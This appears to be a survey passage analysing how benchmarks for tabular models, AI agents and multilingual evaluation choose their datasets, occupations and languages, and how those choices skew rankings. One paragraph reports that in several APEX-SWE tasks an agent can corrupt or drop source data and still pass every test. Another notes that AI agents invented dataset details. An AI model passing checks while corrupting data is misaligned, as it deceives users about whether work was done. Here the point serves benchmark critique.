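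The new rules changed the mix of fields as well as the kinds of data. Medicine and healthcare now supply 38 datasets (27%), while business, marketing and finance supply 51 (36%). The lower minimum size accounts for much of this shift. Of the 38 medical datasets, 27 have fewer rows than TabArena's minimum, compared with 1 of the 51 in business, marketing and finance.

The curators also dropped two of TabArena's original 51 datasets. One was so easy that every model predicted it perfectly, although the TabArena team had found no trivial datasets among its selections. The other was a diabetes dataset that raised ethical concerns. The two groups made different decisions even though they share members and most of their criteria.

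### Where foundation models win and lose

In a comparison of three foundation models with eight other models, the foundation models did best on small tables and on tasks with random splits, while trees and neural networks trained on each table did better on grouped and large data. On half of the datasets, a foundation model was significantly better than every other kind of model, and on another 20% at least one foundation model matched the best of the other models.

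These categories overlap, since 57% of the temporal datasets have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest. To separate the effects, the researchers ran a regression on the best foundation model's rank among 28 entries, each of which is a model with a particular level of tuning. The table shows how many places the foundation model lost when a dataset had each property, with gains shown as negative numbers.

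| Property | Places lost, considered alone | Places lost, other properties held constant |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100,000 training rows | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Grouped split | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| A category column with over 50 values | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Temporal split | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| More than 100 columns | 2.4 | −0.6 |

Only the first two effects remain statistically significant in the last column. Temporal datasets look difficult for foundation models mainly because they tend to be large. Excluding time-dependent tasks therefore hid less of the models' weakness than excluding large and grouped data did.

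On the full benchmark, the top model depends on how the results are combined. RealMLP, tuned and ensembled, had the highest Elo rating, which is based on how often a model beats others. It scored 1283 against 1224 for TabPFN-2.6, which corresponds to winning about 58% of their comparisons. But TabPFN-2.6 had the smallest average gap in error from the best model on each dataset, at 9.6% against 10.3% for RealMLP.

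### How much the caveats matter

Two of the foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT, did not run on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 training rows. The researchers filled in the missing results with those of a random forest with default settings, an older tree-based method. The random forest has one of the lower ratings in the benchmark, so this probably lowers the two models' overall ratings.

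The filled-in results don't explain foundation models' weakness on large datasets, because TabICLv2 and a newer model, TabPFN-3, did run on the large tables and fell far behind. The regression also excluded the filled-in results. On the 120 smaller datasets, where no results were missing, foundation models closed the gap on several kinds of data.

The comparison also gave the trained models an advantage, because the researchers tried 25 random settings for each one and combined the results, but used the foundation models without tuning. At default settings, RealMLP's rating was only 1056, and the best trained model was CatBoost at 1139, below both TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. Tuning RealMLP took about 50 times as long as running TabPFN-2.6. Someone who doesn't want to spend time on tuning might therefore prefer a foundation model for a typical table in this collection.

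The result for grouped data is less certain than the one for large data. Before testing, the researchers removed the column that identifies each group or replaced it with summary statistics. TabPFN-2.6 improved substantially when they kept the column unchanged. For grouped tasks in which each row has its own answer, Kendall's tau between the rankings with and without this step was only 0.43. The researchers conclude that the step puts TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage.

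Both papers declare conflicts of interest. *Beyond IID* has ten authors, four of whom are affiliated with Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN. Another helped create both TabICLv2 and RealMLP. These ties might encourage the authors to favour foundation models, so a finding that those models lose on large and grouped data is more credible.

The ties matter more for TabArena's scope, because some of its authors had also worked on TabPFN, a model suited to small tables with random splits. But the scope doesn't seem to have been chosen to favor TabPFN, since the version available in 2025 could run on only 33 of the 51 datasets, and trained neural networks led the full ranking.

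### What the exclusions hid

By the time of BeyondArena, foundation models dominated on the 49 TabArena datasets that remained. This made them the best choice for the domain that TabArena's curators had declared, but that domain leaves out the tables on which the models are weakest. A reader who looked only at the 49 datasets could still reasonably conclude that foundation models were the best choice for tabular data in general. Erickson and colleagues encourage that conclusion when they describe their results as, to their knowledge, the "most representative assessment" so far of the best methods for tabular data.

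Declared scope is only part of the explanation. On the 20 new datasets in BeyondArena that satisfy TabArena's limits on size and splits, RealMLP beat all three foundation models. *Beyond IID* attributes this to the new datasets often being near the upper size limit, with many columns or categories.

A rule about licences may also have affected the ranking. Eight of the 20 datasets come from competitions on Kaggle, a data science website whose default competition licence had kept several promising datasets out of TabArena. The BeyondArena team avoided much of this problem by publishing code that lets others obtain and prepare the data. Twenty datasets are too few to establish how much this rule mattered, but they show that two collections with the same stated scope can favour different models.

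### Thousands of datasets with lighter checks

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *OmniTabBench*, take the opposite approach. They argue that small collections are vulnerable to selection bias, partly because rankings can change with the particular datasets drawn. They gathered 8,558 datasets from three public sources and used a language model and fixed rules to reduce them to 3,030:

1. The language model read each description and removed datasets that weren't suitable prediction tasks or had no clear target, which left 5,440.
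2. Limits on rows and columns left 5,012.
3. An automatic search for duplicates left 3,847.
4. A difficulty rule left 3,030. It kept a dataset only if at least one of four models scored between 0.1 and 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The difficulty rule removed about a fifth of the remaining datasets, using four of the models that the benchmark compares. This makes the selection depend on those models' abilities, much as adversarial filtering does for exam questions.

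An example record in the paper, for a year of hourly air-quality readings from an Italian city, shows what light checks can miss. According to its description, the sensors drift and missing values appear as −200, but the record lists a missing rate of zero, so the software apparently treated −200 as a real measurement. Jiang and colleagues also used random splits throughout, which puts readings from neighbouring hours in both the training and test data. A score on this table would be weak evidence of how well a model predicts next month's pollution.

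Expert curation is hard to automate. BeyondArena tried using AI agents to fill in missing information about datasets, but the agents invented details and made poor judgements. It also found that Kaggle users often upload copies of datasets under new names without crediting the source. The duplicate check in OmniTabBench compares column names, table dimensions and the distribution of the target, so it catches a renamed file but would miss a copy with one renamed column.

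On the 1,815 datasets that its version of TabPFN could handle, the three families nearly tied. Neural networks were best on 33.9%, boosted trees on 31.6% and TabPFN on 34.5%. Jiang and colleagues credited each family with its best score on each dataset, so neural networks and trees had several attempts and TabPFN had one. TabPFN had the best average rank of any single model. None of the models was tuned, so the tie isn't directly comparable with BeyondArena's results.

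Strict curation leaves fewer datasets, which makes it harder to find properties that predict whether neural networks or trees do better. Herre and colleagues tested hundreds of properties of TabArena's 51 datasets, and after correcting for the number of tests, none was a reliable predictor. They couldn't tell whether no such pattern exists or whether they had too few datasets to find it. Jiang and colleagues did find significant patterns, such as neural networks winning more often on larger tables, but errors in how they prepared and split the data could have influenced those patterns.

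### A separate benchmark for biomedicine

Another response to thin coverage is to build a benchmark for the neglected field. Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) built *TabBioMed* from 94 datasets in eight areas of biomedicine, including health records, drug discovery and genetics. They argue that general collections include such data only incidentally and miss some of its typical characteristics. A table of gene activity, for instance, may have a column for every gene. TabBioMed's widest table has 39,969 columns, while TabArena's has fewer than 1,800.

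The benchmark uses grouped splits where they suit the data, but it excludes tasks that require a model to work directly with images, genetic sequences or changes over time.

Foundation models did best as a family. At least one was among the top five models on 88 of the 94 datasets, compared with 57 for tree-based models and 48 for neural networks. These counts partly depend on how many strong models each family had. The main comparison included five foundation models but only three neural networks, so foundation models had more chances to appear in the top five.

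Differences between individual models were much less clear. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best average ranks, a group that included foundation models, neural networks and tree-based models. TabICLv2 ranked first on average, but LightGBM, which ranked tenth, made predictions about 1,200 times as fast. For a hospital that needs quick predictions, speed may matter more than rank.

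## Agent benchmarks compared with the work people do

Nobody counts all the tables that people analyse, so it is hard to say whether 27% is too large or too small a share of medical datasets for a benchmark like BeyondArena. Governments do count jobs, however. US statistics record how many people hold each kind of job and what they earn, using categories chosen without AI benchmarks in mind. Researchers can sort benchmark tasks into the same categories and compare the two distributions. In this section, "domains" are families of occupations, such as legal or healthcare work, and "work activities" are things people do in many occupations, such as getting information.

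If a domain makes up a share $b_d$ of a benchmark's items and a share $t_d$ of the target population, the ratio

$$R_d = \frac{b_d}{t_d}$$

measures how far the benchmark over-represents it. A ratio of 1 means that the shares match. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, put computer and mathematical occupations at 7.6% of US employment. Measured against employment, a benchmark that contains only programming tasks therefore has a ratio of about 13 for that domain and 0 for every other. The ratio can mislead if researchers put tasks in the wrong domains or choose an unsuitable target.

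### Matching tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations. An agent benchmark tests whether an AI system can complete a task through a series of actions, for example on a website or a computer desktop. O\*NET groups occupations into 23 job families and lists 41 work activities.

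The comparison worked as follows:

1. Sample 10,288 tasks from the 43 benchmarks.
2. Show GPT-5 each task's instructions and the O\*NET categories, and ask for every job family and work activity that applies.
3. Add up the workers in each job family, and multiply by median salaries to estimate total pay.
4. For each work activity, count an occupation's workers in proportion to how important O\*NET rates the activity in that job.
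5. Ask another language model whether each task in an occupation's O\*NET description is digital or physical.

GPT-5 found a valid job family for 91.2% of the sampled tasks and a valid activity for 95.5%. In a check of 90 random tasks, two people and the model agreed on 90.9% of the job-family mappings and 89.3% of the activity mappings. The paper's appendix describes the check differently, with three graduate students, 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. Both accounts suggest that about nine in ten mappings were acceptable. But the students graded the model's answers instead of sorting the tasks themselves, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

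Some disagreements come from tasks that fit two domains. A request to build a music recommendation system could be classified as media because of its subject or as computing because of the work involved. Such choices affect how dominant programming appears.

GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from OpenAI, allows a separate check because experts wrote its tasks for particular occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) used the official occupation codes to place GDPval's 220 public tasks in 13 job families. GPT-5 mapped the same number of public tasks to only 11, so it missed at least two. For instance, a model that sees only the instructions may classify a factory supervisor's scheduling task as ordinary office work.

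### Where the tasks are concentrated

Wang and colleagues found that benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. Three other domains received little attention even though most of their work is digital.

| Domain | Tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 270 |
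| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 130 |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 60 |

The shares are out of 19,179 "examples", more than the number of sampled tasks. Each example is probably a match between a task and a job family, since 77.1% of tasks matched more than one family.

A small error rate could change these low figures considerably. If 1% of the matches outside law should have been assigned to law, the legal share would rise from 0.3% to about 1.3%. Law would still have very few tasks, and programming would dominate almost as much as before.

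The benchmarks also covered work activities unevenly. "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers" dominated, and activities that involve interacting with other people were rare, although most jobs require them. Wang and colleagues say that the two dominant activities account for less than 5% of employment, but the figures they give for each, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%.

Either total makes these activities seem less important than they are. Employment is divided among 41 activities, so an even split would give any two of them 4.9%. The benchmarks concentrate on a few activities, but these are at least as prominent in people's jobs as the average activity.

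The sample also affects the results. ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks but make up only 14% of the sample, so the reported shares describe a fairly even mixture of benchmarks. This is reasonable for studying what researchers choose to build. However, the shares don't account for how often developers use each benchmark, so a rarely used one can count as much as SWE-bench.

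### What the coverage figures count

Coverage is the fraction of categories in a reference list that a benchmark's items touch at least once. Wang and colleagues define it as

$$c(\mathcal{E},T) = \frac{|\varphi(\mathcal{E})|}{|\mathcal{P}(T)|}$$

where $\varphi(\mathcal{E})$ is the set of distinct categories that the model assigned to the tasks $\mathcal{E}$, and $\mathcal{P}(T)$ is the set of all categories in the reference list $T$. They describe each category as a path through a hierarchy, from a job family to an occupation to a specific task. That suggests a very detailed count, since their list includes 743 occupations and 5,806 task descriptions that involve computer use.

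The published percentages appear to count much broader categories. Every domain figure is a rounded multiple of 1/23, and there are 23 job families. GDPval's 47.8%, for example, is 11/23. If that figure referred to occupations, GDPval would have to cover about 355 of the 743, but its tasks come from only 44. Nearly all the activity figures are multiples of 1/41. The exceptions are TravelPlanner, DeepPlanning and Behavioral-1K, whose figures are multiples of 1/9. O\*NET also sorts the activities into nine broader groups, so Wang and colleagues may have used those groups for these three benchmarks.

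The table converts some of the percentages back into counts.

| Benchmark | Tasks sampled | Job families, of 23 | Work activities, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| GAIA | 300 | 11 | 11 |
| Sotopia | 300 | 9 | 19 |
| TheAgentCompany | 175 | 7 | 23 |
| Remote Labor Index | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| SWE-bench | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

A job family counts as covered if at least one task matches it, so legal work is fully covered with only 0.3% of the matches. Adding ten tasks, one for each missing family, would raise the collection's domain coverage from 56.5% to 100%, though these tasks would make up only 0.1% of the sample. Coverage shows which domains are missing, but not whether a covered domain has enough tasks for a useful score.

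Wang and colleagues also used coverage to decide how many tasks to sample, adding tasks in batches of five until coverage grew more slowly than a set threshold. This saves money on benchmarks with thousands of similar tasks, such as the online shopping benchmark WebShop.

The researchers checked the stopping rule by shuffling each sample 500 times and reapplying it. The stopping points were fairly stable, and on average the rule needed only about 14 of WebShop's 300 sampled tasks. But this check couldn't find categories that appeared only in tasks outside the sample, so the rule is better suited to finding a benchmark's common categories than its rare ones. For example, if one task in 1,000 concerned law, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them about 74% of the time.

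### Why another mapping found fewer activities

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026), a study for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, mapped 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 work activities. Only 24 activities had any benchmark. The other 17 were physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching staff and negotiating. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' 43 benchmarks touched 35 activities.

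Hudson classified each benchmark as a whole, by hand, according to what it mainly measures, while Wang and colleagues had a model label individual tasks, so one unusual task could add an activity to the results.

Estimates of how many work activities GDPval covers vary widely. Hudson links a version of it to at least nine, while Wang and colleagues find 24 in the public tasks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), who built the benchmark, count 26 of 41 activities, or 63%. They also count 208 of 1,470 specific O\*NET tasks, a much smaller share at 14%.

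The studies also drew on different benchmarks. Wang and colleagues included Sotopia, which tests social interaction, and two benchmarks of physical work. Hudson used a website that collects published model scores, where tests of knowledge, coding and image understanding are common.

Even Hudson's 24 activities include some weak cases. "Controlling Machines and Processes" has one benchmark, and "Developing Objectives and Strategies" has two, one of which is a bar exam for lawyers. "Inspecting Equipment, Structures, or Materials" has 107, but they include tests of reading charts and scanned documents. Hudson says the mapping still needs validation. The two studies' totals differ, but both find much more testing of information processing than of work with other people.

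### How GDPval chooses occupations

Some benchmark builders start with a list of jobs and then collect tasks for them. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, they chose up to five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

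An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its work was digital. To calculate that share, the researchers used GPT-4o to classify each task as digital or not, and gave more weight to tasks that O\*NET rated as frequent, important and relevant. The cut-off can exclude a lot of computer work, because an occupation that is 59% digital contributes no tasks.

Choosing by total pay also favours well-paid occupations. An occupation with 100,000 workers earning $150,000 each ranks the same as one with 500,000 workers earning $30,000. Each of the 44 chosen occupations then supplies the same number of tasks, 30 to the full set of 1,320 and five to the public set, so the final mix matches neither employment nor pay.

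Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's tasks from their own work. The first version leaves out manual work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. GDPval can therefore include managers while omitting many of their conversations with staff. Its instructions are also unusually complete. GPT-5 did worse when they were cut to an average of 42% of their original length, and it struggled to work out the missing context.

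### How the Remote Labor Index chooses projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and excluded 21 that didn't suit a standardized test. They advertised for past projects in the remaining 43 categories and added some projects from other sources. After review, the benchmark had 240 projects in 23 categories.

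The benchmark excludes local photography, which requires physical presence, and search engine optimization, whose results take time to appear. It also excludes back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website or app that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on the project's web platform. The benchmark includes animation, architecture, product design and video, which people can inspect directly.

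The average project took a professional 28.9 hours, similar to a random sample of Upwork jobs. This suggests the projects are typical of freelance work in length, but it doesn't show that the mix of work matches the market. The researchers placed one advertisement per category, whatever the category's size, and depended on freelancers who were willing and authorized to sell old work, so confidential projects were probably less likely to be included. Freelance work also leaves out much of what employees do, such as managing a team over several years.

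Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval covers many professions through similar tasks, such as writing, web research and administration. They built a competing benchmark, so they may have an interest in criticizing GDPval, but their criticism is consistent with what GDPval excludes, because the jobs a benchmark covers can be more varied than the tasks chosen to represent them.

In late 2025, the best model matched or beat the human professional on 47.6% of GDPval's public tasks, while the best agent did so on 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. The different mix of work may explain part of this gap, but the Remote Labor Index's projects were also about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, and evaluators judged them by a different procedure. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

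### Which distribution to match

Employment is only one possible target. Suppose an economy consists of 700 customer service workers who earn $40,000 each, 200 programmers who earn $130,000, and 100 pharmacists who earn $140,000. The last two columns are also invented.

| Work | Employment | Total pay | Use of AI | Serious harm from AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 70% | 41% | 25% | 5% |
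| Programming | 20% | 38% | 70% | 15% |
| Pharmacy | 10% | 21% | 5% | 80% |

A benchmark with 70% programming tasks would over-represent programmers relative to their share of employment but match current use of AI. Someone studying which workers AI might affect could reasonably choose tasks based on employment, while a company checking how well its product serves existing customers would probably prefer to base them on usage. A safety regulator might want mostly pharmacy tasks, even if few people work as pharmacists.

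Wang and colleagues' activity figures use importance ratings, so they don't measure how workers divide their day. Weighting activities by time spent would give yet another distribution. For example, a pharmacist may consider checking for dangerous drug combinations more important than stocking shelves but spend less time on it.

Weighting tasks by pay helps estimate economic value but gives little weight to badly paid work that many people depend on, such as personal care. It can also make a score depend heavily on a few tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues value each task at the hours it takes multiplied by the occupation's median wage. Values in the public set range from $12.59 to $4,114.20, so the most valuable task adds about 327 times as much to a dollar total as the least valuable.

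Pay and employment are poor measures of the harm that mistakes at work can cause. When experts reviewed the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 had done worse than a human, they rated about 3% of the failures as catastrophic, a category that includes giving the wrong diagnosis. Patwardhan and colleagues note that their estimates of cost savings don't include the cost of such mistakes.

Researchers can change what a benchmark's score represents after building the benchmark by changing the weights. Zeinali and colleagues weighted GDPval's occupations by the GDP of their sector and their share of employment within it. They left pay out of the weights because each task's dollar value already included it, and counting it twice would have given well-paid occupations extra influence.

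In their results, the work AI appears to do best also depends on the measure. GLM 5.2 had its highest success rate in personal care and service, but its highest net dollar value per task in architecture and engineering.

Reweighting GDPval results has the usual limits. The benchmark leaves out many occupations and has only five public tasks for each one it includes, so success on one more task raises an occupation's success rate by 20 percentage points.

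### Whether the focus on programming is a problem

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes sense to concentrate on programming because software can do work in many other fields. An agent that writes good code could analyse a company's accounts or automate a legal search. Progress on coding benchmarks might then help workers in domains that have few benchmarks of their own.

How far this happens is uncertain. Shibaev and colleagues found that small models trained to fix software issues often got worse at other coding tasks, but they didn't test other kinds of work. A direct test would be to train copies of one model with and without extra coding practice, then compare them on legal, managerial and engineering tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't do this.

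Even if coding practice helps, researchers would still have to show that coding scores predict results on legal work before using those scores to compare models for that work.

The reason programming dominates is also unclear. Wang and colleagues attribute it to builders' preference for tasks that are easy to describe and have results that are easy to verify. Automatic tests make programming easy to score, but the study didn't separate this from other explanations. Benchmark builders often know programming well, have plenty of public code to draw on, and may expect high demand for coding tools. To test the explanation, researchers could rate how easy each domain's work is to check, then see whether the rating predicts the domain's share of benchmark tasks after accounting for pay and how much of the work is digital.

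The Remote Labor Index offers some support for the idea that a benchmark's scoring method affects which domains are convenient to include. Its evaluators looked at finished work on a web platform, so its builders excluded back-end programming, which automatic tests can score well.

### Proposals for better benchmarks

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes. Benchmark builders should either target neglected digital domains, such as management and law, or cover many domains and activities. They should make tasks realistic and complex, preferably by having people write them. They should evaluate the steps within a task as well as the final result.

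The third recommendation comes from their analysis of how agents complete tasks. They divided records of agents' actions into steps and measured a task's complexity by the number of its smallest steps. They defined an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold. Even in software engineering, success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex. Outside computing, business and office work, most domains had few tasks with more than six steps, so the benchmarks provide little evidence about complex work there.

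Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that builders publish a one-page record of the work that a benchmark represents. It has four fields:

- Represented activity: the kind of work, chosen from 18 activities that the researchers derived from O\*NET, such as analysis, advising and record-keeping.
- Tested setting: the materials, tools and role that the AI system receives, and the point in the job at which it starts.
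- Required work product: what the system must leave for the next person or program to use.
- Evaluated result: the parts of that product that the scoring checks.

Comparing the last two fields can reveal an evaluation gap, which is a requirement stated in the task or in the benchmark's own claim but not covered by the scoring. Hua and colleagues don't count a requirement as a gap if it comes only from the wider job. For example, one GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving grants to applicants. In practice, an official would also approve and file the assessment, but neither the task nor the benchmark's claim includes those steps. Leaving them out limits what people can conclude from the score, but it isn't a fault in the scoring. The public scoring guide does have a gap, because it doesn't check the stated requirement that the tool work for all types of applicant.

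Hua and colleagues also examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark. In 13 of them, an agent could change or omit source data and still pass every test. One task is to write a script that uploads a file of user records. They wrote three faulty scripts, including one that uploaded only the first record and another that scrambled the email addresses, and all three passed all six tests. Wang and colleagues' method uses only a task's instructions, so it could count this task towards an activity such as "Documenting/Recording Information" even though the score doesn't show whether the records are correct. Hua and colleagues fixed this by adding one check that compares the uploaded records with the original file.

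## Languages, countries and cultures in test data

The job statistics in the previous section describe the United States. A benchmark could match American employment exactly without measuring how well a model answers a Nigerian law student or a Vietnamese patient. In this section, "domains" are the languages, countries and cultures that test items come from or refer to.

### Places named in question-answering benchmarks

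Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025), in *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks*, examined 30 question-answering and reading-comprehension benchmarks. They took the 20 most cited with active leaderboards on Papers With Code, then added the ten that appeared most often in the reports on 40 popular language models. The first author and one of 12 outside coders filled in the same questionnaire about each benchmark's paper, with questions on who wrote the items, in what language, and whether the builders had checked for social bias. Agreement on the yes-or-no questions was high, with a kappa of 0.78.

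They also used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to look up the people, places and events mentioned in 20 of the datasets. Some of these datasets already had links to Wikipedia articles. For the others, software matched names in the text to Wikidata entries.

All but one of the 30 benchmarks were in English only, and the exception was a translation of an English one. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google, 56% of the location names were the United States and 9% the United Kingdom. In StrategyQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote with Wikipedia as inspiration, 31% were the United States, 15% the United Kingdom, and 4% each Brazil and Japan. StrategyQA yielded only 183 location names, so 4% is about seven mentions. Christianity or Catholicism was among the three most common religions in 14 of the 15 benchmarks with enough data to compare.

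The software's matches contain errors. It linked names in GSM8K to 480 real people, many of the men athletes, although the dataset's arithmetic problems mostly feature invented characters. It presumably matched ordinary first names to famous people. BoolQ's figures are more reliable because they come from existing Wikipedia links.

Whether 56% is too much depends on the target population. It might suit a search product used mainly by Americans, but it is far too high to support a claim about knowledge of the world. Kraft and colleagues call a benchmark socially biased if its skew follows existing inequalities of power. They don't compare the datasets with a particular target population.

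They also wanted to know whether the skews reflect the backgrounds of the people who made the benchmarks, but the papers disclose too little to test this statistically. For 17 of the 29 benchmarks with human annotators, the papers reported nothing about the annotators, and none gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Four papers named a country or region, always the United States, Canada or North America. Even complete records might not have settled the question, because a test needs to compare creators from different places. The American tilt could also come from the sources, since English Wikipedia and English search queries would introduce it regardless of who wrote the questions.

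### Cultural knowledge in MMLU

MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, is a common basis for multilingual tests. Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, checked how much of it depends on knowing a particular culture. They took 50 questions from each subject, 2,850 in all, and had 200 annotators mark whether a correct answer required any of the following:

- cultural knowledge, such as a group's customs or beliefs
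- geographic knowledge, meaning knowledge tied to a region
- knowledge of an English dialect, such as local slang

At least three people reviewed each question, and a label counted if at least half of them applied it. By this rule, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive and the other 2,058 were culturally neutral. The 28% figure gives every subject equal weight, so the share may differ in the full exam, where some subjects have many more questions.

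Among the questions that needed knowledge of one region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Together, the two regions account for 84.9% of these questions but at most about 16% of the whole sample, since only about two thirds of the sensitive questions involved geography. Of the questions tied to one culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture and 1.1% African cultures.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 on all 2,850 questions and again on each subset. On average, 5.7 models per language changed rank on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the neutral ones. Most moved only one or two places.

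This comparison exaggerates the effect of culture. A model's overall score is a weighted average of its scores on the two subsets:

$$s_{\text{all}} = 0.72\,s_{\text{neutral}} + 0.28\,s_{\text{sensitive}}$$

If a model scores 10 points higher on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones, its sensitive score is 7.2 points above its overall score, while its neutral score is only 2.8 points below. The smaller, sensitive subset would therefore tend to produce more rank changes even if the annotators had assigned the labels at random. Its size also makes its scores noisier.

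The subsets also differ in subject. The humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions but 10% of the neutral ones, while science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) make up 3% of the sensitive questions and 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is relatively good at the humanities could therefore rank higher on the sensitive subset than on the neutral one without knowing more about Western culture than its rivals.

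Singh and colleagues also built a smaller version with 200 sensitive and 200 neutral questions per language, and report that rankings still changed more on the sensitive questions. The two sets are now equal in size, but they may still cover different subjects. A cleaner test would compare sensitive and neutral questions from the same subject.

### What translation leaves unchanged

Translating every question in an exam leaves each subject's share unchanged, because every subject has an acceptance rate of 100% in the formula for domain shares. If 3% of the English questions are about American law, 3% of the Yoruba questions are too. A good score on those questions shows that a model can answer questions about American law in Yoruba, which is little use to someone who wants advice on Nigerian law. MMLU's questions on moral scenarios specify moral standards in the US, and the translated instructions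 would still do so.

Translating a test gives every language the same questions, so a difference in scores can't come from one country's exam being harder. But bad translation can still cause a difference. Professional reviewers edited 38.5% of the machine-translated questions that Singh and colleagues gave them in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that correcting errors in the data and use of MGSM, a translated set of 250 school mathematics problems, effectively eliminated the gap between languages for stronger models. Those models were already near the top of the scale in every language, so a harder test might still reveal a gap.

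### Exams from 52 countries

The alternative is to collect questions that people in each country wrote for their own use. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) gathers 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from 1,926 exams, including school and university exams, professional tests for lawyers and doctors, and driving and boating licence tests. About 40% of the questions came from existing benchmarks, and native speakers checked most of the newly collected ones against the originals.

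Romanou and colleagues classified each exam by how much its answers depend on the region.

| Kind of exam | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Not regional | Mathematics, physics | 34.4% |
| Explicitly regional | Local law, licensing rules | 18.8% |
| Cultural | A country's own history | 16.4% |
| Implicitly regional | Business practice | 30.4% |

They assigned these labels to whole exams, so a general question in a local law exam counts as regional.

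History exams are the best evidence that local knowledge is a separate difficulty, because many countries test both their own history and world history. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. Comparing the two within a language removes much of the effect of subject and language, although one exam may still be harder than the other.

Benchmarks built from local exams favour countries that publish multiple-choice tests under suitable licences. Romanou and colleagues also dropped questions that needed an image or a table. Their main subset has up to 550 questions per language, 500 from regional subjects and 50 from STEM. STEM therefore makes up about 9% of a full set, compared with a third of the MMLU sample. A model's scores on the two benchmarks can differ for this reason alone.

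Comparisons between languages are also harder, because a low score in Persian may mean that the Persian exams are difficult. The scoring procedure can affect results too. When the researchers raised GPT-4o's answer limit from 50 to 512 tokens, its score rose by 17 points in Uzbek but hardly changed in many other languages. In the languages with the largest gains, the model had often explained itself before answering, and the shorter limit cut it off.

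In *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a local exam predicts users' preferences better. They ranked 30 models on several Chinese-language benchmarks and compared each ranking with the ranking from Chinese-language votes on Chatbot Arena.

| Benchmark in Chinese | Origin | Rank correlation with users' votes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Machine translation from English | 0.47 |
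| Global MMLU | Human translation from English | 0.49 |
| CMMLU | Chinese exams | 0.68 |
| ARC (science) | Machine translation from English | 0.82 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | Translation from English | 0.86 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that localized benchmarks are crucial. The first three rows support this conclusion, though 30 models are too few for a precise comparison. But the translated science and mathematics tests predicted the votes better than the local exam did, so a benchmark's subject may matter more than its origin for this purpose. The votes also measure general preference, so a model could be popular overall and still give bad advice on Chinese law.

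### Two censuses of multilingual benchmarks

Wu and colleagues also counted benchmarks by language and by the country of the institutions that made them. They found 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that introduced labelled datasets in languages other than English. English was still the most common language because many of these datasets also include it. Institutions in 148 countries took part, but China, India, Germany, the UK and the US accounted for at least 40% of the work. China's share grew from 10.4% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024. Convenience also appears to have influenced the choice of subjects. News supplied 17% of the datasets and social media 13%, compared with 4.5% for health and 3.8% for law.

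The more recent *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. It found that 56% of the data was translated from English, which seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that 61.4% of benchmarks used untranslated text.

The main reason is probably that they counted different things. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in a dataset separately. Suppose nine teams each write a dataset in their own language and a tenth translates an English dataset into 40 languages. Nine of the ten datasets are untranslated, but 40 of the 49 pairs of dataset and language (82%) are translations. The share of datasets describes what dataset builders do, while the share of pairs is closer to what a speaker of a randomly chosen language will find.

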